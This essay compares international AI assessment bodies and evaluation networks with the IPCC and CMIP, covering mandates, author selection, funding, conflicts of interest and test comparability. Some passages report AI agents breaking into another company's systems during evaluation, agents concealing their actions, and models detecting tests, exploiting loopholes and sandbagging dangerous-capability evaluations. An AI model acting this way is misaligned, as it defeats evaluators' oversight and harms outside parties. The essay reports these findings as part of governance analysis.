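# Governing shared AI models and evaluations: lessons from the IPCC and climate model intercomparison

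## The climate institutions, the AI institutions and how far they compare

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses what researchers know about climate change. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is a programme in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments on their different models and publish the results in a common format. Together they turn many models and thousands of papers into evidence that governments accept in negotiations. Since 2023, many researchers, company heads and diplomats have wanted something similar for artificial intelligence. By 2026, three international efforts were doing part of that work: a scientific panel at the United Nations, a separate series of expert reports on AI safety, and a network of government institutes that evaluate AI systems. How much these efforts can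 borrow from the climate bodies depends on what those bodies do and whether their methods apply to AI.

### The IPCC and CMIP

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The UN General Assembly endorsed its creation that year, according to the IPCC. The panel currently has 195 member governments. Their delegates meet in plenary at least once a year and, according to the IPCC, decide by consensus on the budget and on the outline and approval of each report.

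Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports in each assessment cycle, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. Of the three working groups, Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to limit climate change. A separate task force maintains the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions.

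The IPCC says that it does no research of its own. Its authors read the published literature, judge how strong the evidence is on each question, and point out where researchers disagree. The IPCC (2024) also describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors may describe the effects of a given cut in emissions, but they do not tell any government to make the cut.

Much of the literature on future warming rests on climate models, which are computer programs that calculate how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice change over time. A model divides the globe into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and tracks properties such as temperature, wind and moisture in each one. It applies the laws of physics, such as the conservation of energy and the way gases absorb heat, to calculate what passes between neighbouring boxes over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it has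 simulated decades or centuries. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. Different modelling centres choose different formulas, which is one of the main reasons models disagree. Models also allow researchers to run experiments that would be impossible on the Earth itself. For example, a modeller can run the program with doubled carbon dioxide, then run it again without the change and compare the results.

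CMIP sets common experiments for climate modelling centres. If each centre chose its own, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or because of the experiments. Participating centres must run a small set of experiments and may add others. Researchers anywhere can then analyse the published output and write papers about it, which IPCC authors assess. Simulation results therefore pass through a public archive, a journal and an assessment before they reach a minister, and different people check them at each stage.

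CMIP also plans around the IPCC's needs. Its current, seventh phase has introduced an "Assessment Fast Track", a small set of experiments intended to support national and international assessments, including the IPCC's next one. The two organisations remain separate, though many scientists work for both. CMIP produces results that can be compared across models, the IPCC judges what the whole literature supports, and neither has to do the other's job to do its own.

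### From "an IPCC for AI" to a UN resolution

Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IPCC multiplied in 2023. In July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One, an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI" with the IPCC as a precedent, would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues expected that the commission would have little research to assess and would have to fight the politicisation of its work.

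*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), a newspaper article by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, brought the idea to a wider public in October. Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and Schmidt had run Google. They complained that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what they proposed to regulate, and called for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) to evaluate the state of AI, its risks and its likely course. Like the IPCC, the panel would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, which they thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest.

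Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller plan with seven design principles. The panel would confine itself to safety and security, have no regulatory power, receive stable funding, and protect corporate secrets so that companies would share detailed information with it. Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, were among the proposal's seven authors.

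The plan borrowed from the IPCC selectively. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and said that the IPCC worked in the same way. This is half right, because scientists write the IPCC's reports, but its members are governments and its plenary is full of officials. The plan also gave the new panel tasks that a literature review could not complete. For example, the panel was to find out who is deploying which systems, and where. Companies have this information, but most of it is not in journals. The panel would help to produce metrics where agreed ones were missing, which is closer to CMIP's job than to the IPCC's. Three of the plan's seven authors ran, or had run, companies in the industry that the panel would assess, so they had relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome.

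Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body like the IPCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. James Broughel, responding to Schmidt in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the IPCC's own reports had drawn wide criticism.

Nobody set up IPAIS, but in November 2023 the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned an expert report on advanced AI instead. The United Nations took a slower and broader route. An advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel, member states promised one in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

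Some observers had argued for such a division of labour. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI site, endorsed a scheme in which the UN would build consensus among governments at its own pace while another organisation reported more often on extreme risks.

The negotiators then left out a plenary of governments, which oversees the IPCC but has no equivalent above the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have at least limited administrative guidance over the panel. The countries of the Global North opposed any such role. Calling the panel an "IPCC for AI" fairly describes its purpose but is misleading about how it is governed.

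### The three AI bodies

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel) in February 2026. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs.

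The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties in Geneva. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

The International AI Safety Report series came out of the Bletchley summit. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and also co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. More than 100 experts helped with the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union commented on the draft, but the writers kept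 full discretion over the text. The report covers risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI's capabilities, which is a narrower scope than the UN AI Panel's. Like the IPCC, the writers synthesise research and recommend no particular policy.

Both of these bodies do the same kind of work as the IPCC. The closest equivalent to CMIP is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which government institutes work out how to test AI systems. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

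The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts 35 notable AI models from Chinese institutions in 2025, against 59 from American ones and 13 from the rest of the world. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document on good practice, which the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The document advises evaluators on how to make their results comparable but, unlike CMIP, does not require every participant to run a set of experiments.

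### What "AI model" can mean

Climate scientists and AI researchers mean different things by "model". In discussions of AI governance, "AI model" can refer to at least three things.

In AI, "model" can mean a system under test. When a government institute examines a new chatbot to find out whether it would help someone break into a computer network, the chatbot is the object of study. It doesn't represent anything else, so its counterpart in the climate comparison is the Earth rather than a climate model.

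It can mean a risk model, an explicit calculation of how likely and how severe some harm from AI is. Take fraud, with invented numbers. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $10 million a year.

If AI tools raise the success rate to 4%, the expected loss doubles, and the extra $10 million is the model's estimate of the loss due to AI. A test of a chatbot might help estimate the change in the success rate, much as a measurement of the ocean helps set up a climate model. Serious risk models have many more steps, but like climate models, they are simplified representations that let someone ask what would happen if one thing changed.

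A shared AI model can also be an instrument, an AI system that people use to learn about something other than AI. Some weather models now learn from decades of past records instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Another example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. According to the UN AI Panel, it has covered more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. When governments rely on such an instrument for flood warnings or harvest forecasts, they face the same questions people have long asked about climate models, such as who maintains it and how anyone would notice that it had gone wrong.

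Only risk models and instruments are comparable to climate models. This matters most when results differ. If ten climate models give different figures for future warming, at most one can be exactly right, because they all describe the same planet. Ten chatbots' scores on a hacking test may all be correct, however much they differ, because the chatbots are separate products with different abilities. Averaging those scores would give no information about risk. For chatbots, the disagreement worth studying is between two institutes that test the same one and get different results.

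The same software can be an instrument or a system under test, depending on the question people are asking. For example, a language model that a ministry uses as an instrument to forecast food prices becomes a system under test when someone checks it for safety.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI systems are mostly private products. The UN AI Panel attributes 91% of the notable models of 2025 to the private sector. Developers have information about their systems that nobody else can see, and they design most of the safety tests for their own products. Government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The IPCC has never faced this problem on a similar scale, because most of the research it assesses is public and academic.

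AI expertise has also moved to industry. The OECD-hosted article *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* reports that the share of new AI PhDs staying in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, when more than 70% went to industry. This makes it hard for an assessment body to find people who know the systems and have no stake in them. Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

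There are partial exceptions. Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so outsiders can examine the model directly. Major companies have also promised outside evaluators more access, but access is not itself evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026).

AI also changes within months. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which is tolerable because the underlying physics doesn't change in that time. The UN AI Panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a report on the IPCC's schedule would be useless even if the trend ended much sooner.

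AI tests become outdated just as quickly. According to the UN AI Panel's July report, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In the same report, the best models score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023. Scores that high leave little room to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

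The AI bodies have adapted to this by publishing more often. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the UN AI Panel published a thematic brief by 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). No IPCC procedure is fast enough to do this. To publish that quickly, however, the panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that such briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

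AI systems can behave differently when someone is testing them, a problem with no climate parallel because the atmosphere does not react to being measured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The UN AI Panel adds that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, with or without human instructions to do so.

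CMIP's openness lets any researcher check any result, but the same openness would spoil many AI tests. If test questions and answers are public, a model may have memorised them in training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions secret.

Finally, AI has no agreed theory to play the role that physics plays in climate modelling. Conservation of energy holds in a world with twice the carbon dioxide, which gives modellers a reason to trust calculations about conditions nobody has observed, even though much of a climate model is approximation. AI forecasters rely on trends, expert surveys and informed judgement. Expert estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, according to the OECD-hosted article. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate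 dramatically, a range that reflects the evidence but rules out very little.

### What can be done without a theory

People can assess AI before it has a theory comparable to the physics behind climate models. Much of the IPCC's work does not depend on equations of motion. Working Group II assesses how farmers and cities adapt to a changing climate, and Working Group III assesses policies and technologies. Like reviewers in medicine and economics, both groups collect the studies, judge the quality of each, and report where the results agree.

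The same procedure works on AI. The UN AI Panel, for example, compares two findings on employment. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The panel's members read the contrast as evidence that one technology can have different results under different institutions. Two countries may not be enough to show that, but the comparison is useful to a labour minister and doesn't require a theory of intelligence. According to the OECD-hosted article, consensus can be as simple as agreeing on what is not known.

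Common tests can also work without a theory, just as regulators judge new medicines by trials even when the biology is poorly understood. Two teams with the same system need to use the same settings, ask the same questions and score the answers by the same rules, which the network's July 2026 guidance begins to cover. If the teams then get different results, they can look for the cause in the system or in their own methods.

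This reply seems right, but it answers only the objection about theory. Physics lets climate scientists reason from conditions they have observed to conditions they have not, but a test score describes only one version of one system under the settings the evaluators used. The next version may come out before they have written up the result. A shared protocol does not solve the problems of secrecy or test-aware behaviour either. If a system performs worse whenever it detects a test, ten institutes could run the same test on it, get the same score, and all underestimate what it can do.

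## Commissioning an assessment and choosing its authors

Much of what an assessment concludes follows from decisions made before the writing starts. Someone has to choose the questions and the authors, someone has to pay, and the authors may have a stake in the answers. The IPCC, the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report handle these matters differently. Much of the public criticism of the UN AI Panel so far concerns these matters more than the panel's findings.

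### Who asks the questions

At the IPCC, governments agree on the outline of each report before the authors begin, so ministers receive answers to questions that their own officials helped to choose. The drawback is that getting 195 governments to agree takes time.

The UN AI Panel has much more freedom. The UN General Assembly asked it to cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which includes almost everything except military uses. The panel takes this exception to rule out part of the risk that people will use AI to misuse chemistry and biology, because some of that risk is military. The co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, but delegates cannot strike out a chapter. In its July 2026 report, the panel offered to take on tasks from member states. It also listed subjects for future briefs, ranging from child safety to financial markets, and did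 not need governments to approve the list.

One government, Britain's, commissioned the AI Safety Report and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The report's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final say on its scope, writers and wording.

From the start, the scope was limited to the risks of the most advanced systems. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that many countries care at least as much about missing out on AI's benefits. Ireland's representative added a short dissent to the interim version, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". A report on risks alone will sound negative however fair its authors are,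 so the objection was really to the scope they had been given.

### Choosing the authors

Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, using standard forms that cover each candidate's field and publications. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of experts elected by the governments, then selects from the nominees. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the Bureau weighs topical expertise against the balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.

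Anyone could apply to join the UN AI Panel. The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026 (Euronews, 2026). The Assembly had ruled out UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

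Governments had limited influence over this choice, even though the General Assembly voted on it. They could nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration", but the Assembly then received a list with exactly as many names as seats. The cap on members of any one nationality favours geographic breadth over knowledge of the most advanced AI systems, because American and Chinese institutions build most of them. That is defensible for a body that wants every country to listen to it.

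The chair of the AI Safety Report picks the writers and a group of senior advisers. Countries nominate only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts, and can choose anyone they like. The UK government's published list of members includes professors, France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure. Serving officials can therefore take part in the discussion without controlling the text.

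At least five members of the UN AI Panel (Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) also appear in the author list that Bommasani gives for the first AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts to coordinate two such efforts. However, sharing experts makes agreement between the two bodies weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be. The UN panel's July report also cites the AI Safety Report for one of its main themes, that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late.

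### Who writes the rules

The plenary of governments writes the IPCC's rules of procedure, and the Bureau administers them. The rules cover conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and approved, the roles of experts and how decisions are made.

The countries that negotiated the UN AI Panel could not agree on anything so detailed. The first draft of the resolution, from 19 March 2025, would have set up two bodies: an advisory committee of 40 people whom the General Assembly would elect, and an expert committee of 20 whom the Secretary-General would appoint. By 17 July it was in its fourth revision, and the version that countries adopted in August set up a single panel of 40.

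The developing countries wanted a limited guiding role for governments, which the Global North opposed, and more involvement in nominating experts, as their negotiator Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article. The two sides agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's influence, since its agencies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for the same donors. They could not agree on a fuller set of principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency". Oweke gives one side's account, and a European diplomat might give a different one, but he is right that the resolution is vague.

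It contains no rules of procedure and no process for making them. That left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules, which they must also administer.

The panel does not appear to have published any rules since. It may well have adopted some, because it would have been hard for 40 people to hold a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings in three months without them. The July report has only a disclaimer, which describes the contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Outsiders cannot tell how many members must agree before a sentence goes in, or what a member who objects can do.

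The AI Safety Report's rules fit on a few pages and have been public since February 2024. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the advisory panel. If they can't, the chair decides. Advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also allow high-quality sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because journals publish too slowly for such a fast-moving field.

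Pouget and colleagues fairly criticise the British government for setting these procedures unilaterally and giving the chair full editorial control. The rules also applied only to the first two versions of the first report, with a review due before any later one. But readers can look up how Ireland's objection got into the report, which is more than they can do for the UN panel's report.

### The secretariat and the money

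Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) run the UN AI Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on an inter-agency group. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including that group, and named no lead office. The secretariat ended up within ODET, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

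According to the staff list in the July report, the head of ODET, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and eight ODET staff handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

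The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. But the secretariat may give "substantive support" when the panel requests it, which goes beyond the administrative and logistical help that Oweke says governments had in mind. This matters for the July report, which describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for AI developers, governments and scientists to hold regular discussions. That view is reasonable, and the panel may have reached it entirely on its own. But UN staff helped to prepare the report, and the UN would gain from the proposal, so a sceptical reader would want to know who suggested it.

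The IPCC depends largely on voluntary contributions from governments, which has recently caused a budget crisis. The UN AI Panel also relies on voluntary contributions, but from a wider range of donors. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged states, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector to contribute. The resolution's only condition is that contributions be public, so it would not stop an AI company from helping to fund the panel that assesses its products.

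The panel has so far named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that began with the fortune of eBay's founder. The July report says the panel could not have done its work without them. The AI Safety Report's main backer is easier to identify, because the British government commissioned the report, provided the secretariat and owned the copyright in the first two versions.

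### Declaring interests

An expert who works for an AI developer, or whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants, has a conflict of interest but may still give honest and accurate advice about that developer. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, but disclosing the conflict gives them some basis for judging the advice.

Tucker and colleagues compare how three established bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC, the usual model for AI assessments, is the least open of the three, because its authors declare their interests in confidence and a standing committee reviews the declarations.

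Members of the UN AI Panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and must keep doing so while they serve. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures or set up a committee to judge them. Members are also "experts on mission" for the UN, which means they have promised not to take instructions about their work from any government or other source. This promise covers instructions from an employer, but it does little about the more common problem of members whose views have been shaped by years in one company or school of thought.

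The AI Safety Report's principles require openness about contributors' interests but don't specify what contributors must declare or what happens when a conflict turns up.

### The critique of July 2026

A week after the UN panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or states. They complained that it had named its donors without giving the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help, and that it had published no declarations of members' interests. They said explicitly that none of this was evidence of capture.

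Germany illustrates their complaint about money. It is one of the three governments that pay for the panel and one of the three countries with two members on it. There is no sign that the two are connected, and the strength of German computer science could easily explain both seats. But ruling out a connection would require knowing how much Germany gave, when, and on what terms.

Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. This worry seems weaker because the resolution has the panel present its report to governments but gives them no power to approve it, and the panel claims full discretion over the contents.

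They also accused the panel of relying on evidence it had warned about. The July report cautions that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet, in their view, its claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The reference list partly supports this criticism, since it includes safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's technical report on one of its models, and a Google blog post about the company's momentum. One of their examples is less convincing, because the estimate of how quickly AI agents' tasks are lengthening comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests developers' models but doesn't sell any. Citing a company's safety policy as evidence of what the policy contains is also harmless. But when a company's own measurement is the only one available, the panel should explain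 how far it trusts the figure and why.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but had obscured it by presenting a broad consensus. The July report does list questions on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity and jobs, but it doesn't identify which of its other conclusions the members argued about.

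The critics also had two objections to the report's emphasis. They thought it put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave less thorough treatment to the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. This is partly a matter of taste, as the report has whole sections on human rights, child safety and languages, but they were right that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics. They also wanted the report to build on laws and agreements already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They argued that writing these off encourages governments to act at their own discretion, and gave the example of the US export-control order of June 2026, which made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. But the panel's complaint was that few existing instruments measure whether they work, and the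 fact that a law is in force doesn't answer that complaint.

As remedies, they propose that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions and records of its deliberations, and present competing views where members disagree. Governments and the UN secretariat should publish every member's interests and the terms of every donation, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. They should also pool donations so that no country's money supports a particular output, and separate the scientific work from ODET.

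Tucker and colleagues disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel does not seem to have answered the article. Four days before it appeared, the panel had published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that basic security practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. These harsh findings don't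 settle whether the ties influenced the panel, because a donor may have reasons to want AI risk taken seriously as well as reasons to want it played down. Published declarations of interest would have let readers judge the ties before a newspaper investigated them.

### Three other designs

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop in July 2024, when the UN panel was still a proposal in a draft agreement. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. Involving more countries makes a report more acceptable but slows it down. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the report more rigorous but excludes the most recent information, which companies hold.

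They proposed dividing the work between the UN and a separate group of independent scientists. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, which would involve governments deeply, cover a broad range of subjects and work in cycles of several years. The scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The two would cooperate, perhaps under a memorandum in which the UN formally requested the scientists' reports, but neither would have to wait for the other.

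The second report needed a permanent host, and none of the three candidates was ideal. The network of AI safety institutes could probably withstand political disputes but included few countries. The OECD had the most relevant experience but also a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was independent and inclusive, but its funding was uncertain.

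The UN did not follow this advice. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments' support. The UN AI Panel is close to what they warned against. There are now two expert-led assessments of AI, each chaired or co-chaired by Bengio, and no assessment that governments own.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes combining both functions in one organisation. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people, none with direct ties to industry or government, would draft an annual report from the work of four working groups. An Advisory Council of 40 states would approve the experts and then the report. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds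 majority.

If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. The proposal's main attraction is that a few governments could not water down a finding, as they can when a body works by consensus. But 14 states could block the report, since approval also needs two-thirds, and 27 could rewrite a scientific finding over the experts' objections. Governments cannot do that at the IPCC, where any change needs the authors' agreement. Morse and colleagues defend the rule as suitable for a panel that has to publish every year, and it would certainly be quicker than consensus. For politically sensitive findings, though, it protects the scientists less than the IPCC's slower procedure does.

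Bommasani would leave governments out and turn to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He distinguishes between collecting evidence, which he thinks the AI Safety Report does well, and getting scientists to form a consensus, which he thought nobody was doing. NeurIPS could try this with few resources, through a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of the participants before and after. He suggests starting with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which evaluations count as state of the art, or whether the computing power used in training is a sensible threshold for regulation.

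The proposal is persuasive on questions like these, because AI researchers are the right people to ask and many of them already attend NeurIPS. It is much less persuasive on AI's effects on jobs, schools or elections, where a conference of machine learning researchers has no special authority. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and thinks it could manage the conflict of interest as it does in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, and if much of the conference depends on the industry, there may be too few people without a conflict to take on the question.

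### Does independence from governments cost influence?

The designs differ mainly in how closely they involve governments. Oweke and the Carnegie paper both suppose that a panel which keeps governments at a distance gains scientific credibility but loses political influence. The IPCC is the main evidence that involving governments increases influence. Governments approve its summaries, and their negotiators are then not supposed to reopen the same points in UN climate talks. Bommasani links the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

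Other cases fit less well. The Stern Review of 2006, on the economics of climate change, was written for the British government alone, and Pouget and colleagues themselves cite it as having influenced the UN without any formal arrangement. The UN's scientific committee on radiation lets governments commission reports and comment on drafts but not approve them, and its findings are still influential, though radiation science is more settled than AI and only 31 countries belong. Conversely, governments approve the summaries of the biodiversity panel IPBES, but a 2019 review still found that it needed to do more to inform policy. Government approval seems to increase a report's influence without being necessary or sufficient for it.

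The claim about credibility also needs qualifying. Independence from governments let the UN AI Panel publish a severe brief about a named American company within months, which would have been difficult if the United States and other governments had been able to negotiate the wording. But that independence did not address the main concerns of Tucker and colleagues, which were about donors, companies and undisclosed interests.

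Both halves of the claim also fail to distinguish between governments helping to choose the questions, authors and rules and governments editing the findings. Editing the findings is the greater threat to the science, and by Oweke's account the developing countries had asked only for a share in those choices. Countries could have given them that share through a small council that approved the rules of procedure and the budget but never saw a draft.

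Without such a council, governments have only cruder forms of power over the panel. A government that dislikes a report cannot ask for a better procedure, but it can stop its voluntary funding or vote to end the panel in 2027, when the General Assembly can decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Only donors can withdraw funding, and the three governments that have paid so far all belong to the Global North, which had opposed giving governments any link to the panel.

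## Making different teams run the same tests

An assessment panel can only compare results from comparable tests. CMIP addresses this with a small set of compulsory experiments, shared input data, a common output format, an open archive and a menu of optional experiments. In 2026, researchers applied the method to AI models of the atmosphere with few changes. Government institutes have also jointly tested chatbots and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), but so far they have learned more about testing than about the systems they tested.

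### How CMIP makes models comparable

Modellers call the compulsory set the DECK, for Diagnosis, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which has eight experiments: a control run with the atmosphere of 1850, a simulation of 1850 to 2021, two runs in which carbon dioxide rises (one suddenly, one by 1% a year), a run of the atmosphere alone, and three short runs that measure how much a change in the atmosphere alters the planet's energy balance.

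Every centre feeds its model the same inputs, called forcings. These include the concentrations of 43 gases, emissions of smoke and other pollution, land use, volcanic eruptions and the strength of sunlight. Without shared inputs, a centre that assumed a larger eruption in 1991 would simulate a cooler 1992 than the others, and an analyst might mistake the difference for a property of the model.

Centres save their output in standard files, with standard names and units, so one program can read every model's results. The data request starts from 132 basic variables, and 106 scientists from 25 countries helped to compile the full list. The files go into a network of public archives, the Earth System Grid Federation. Each centre also fills in a standard description of its model, because users had complained of having to piece such descriptions together from journal articles, websites and databases.

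CMIP leaves some choices to the modelling centres. Before the control run, a centre has to run its model until the simulated climate settles, which can take thousands of simulated years. CMIP prescribes no method for this but asks centres to document what they did. Analysts can work with this because the control run shows how much the simulated climate still drifts, so they can allow for the drift in the other runs.

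Groups of researchers also design their own comparison projects beyond the DECK, on topics such as clouds or ice sheets, and centres join the ones that interest them.

### What two of the runs reveal

In the abrupt quadrupling run, the modeller takes the simulated world of 1850, instantly quadruples its carbon dioxide and keeps it at that level for 300 years. Nobody expects such a change, but it is useful because it is large enough to make the model's response stand out from its natural fluctuations.

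Researchers use the run mainly to estimate the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Few centres can keep the model running until the simulated ocean finishes warming, so researchers estimate the final temperature rise. In an invented example, the planet at first absorbs 7 watts per square metre more than it gives off, and this excess shrinks to 2 watts by the time the surface has warmed by 5°C. Each degree of warming has removed 1 watt, so the excess would reach zero at 7°C of warming. The run quadruples carbon dioxide, which is two doublings, so the climate sensitivity is about 3.5°C.

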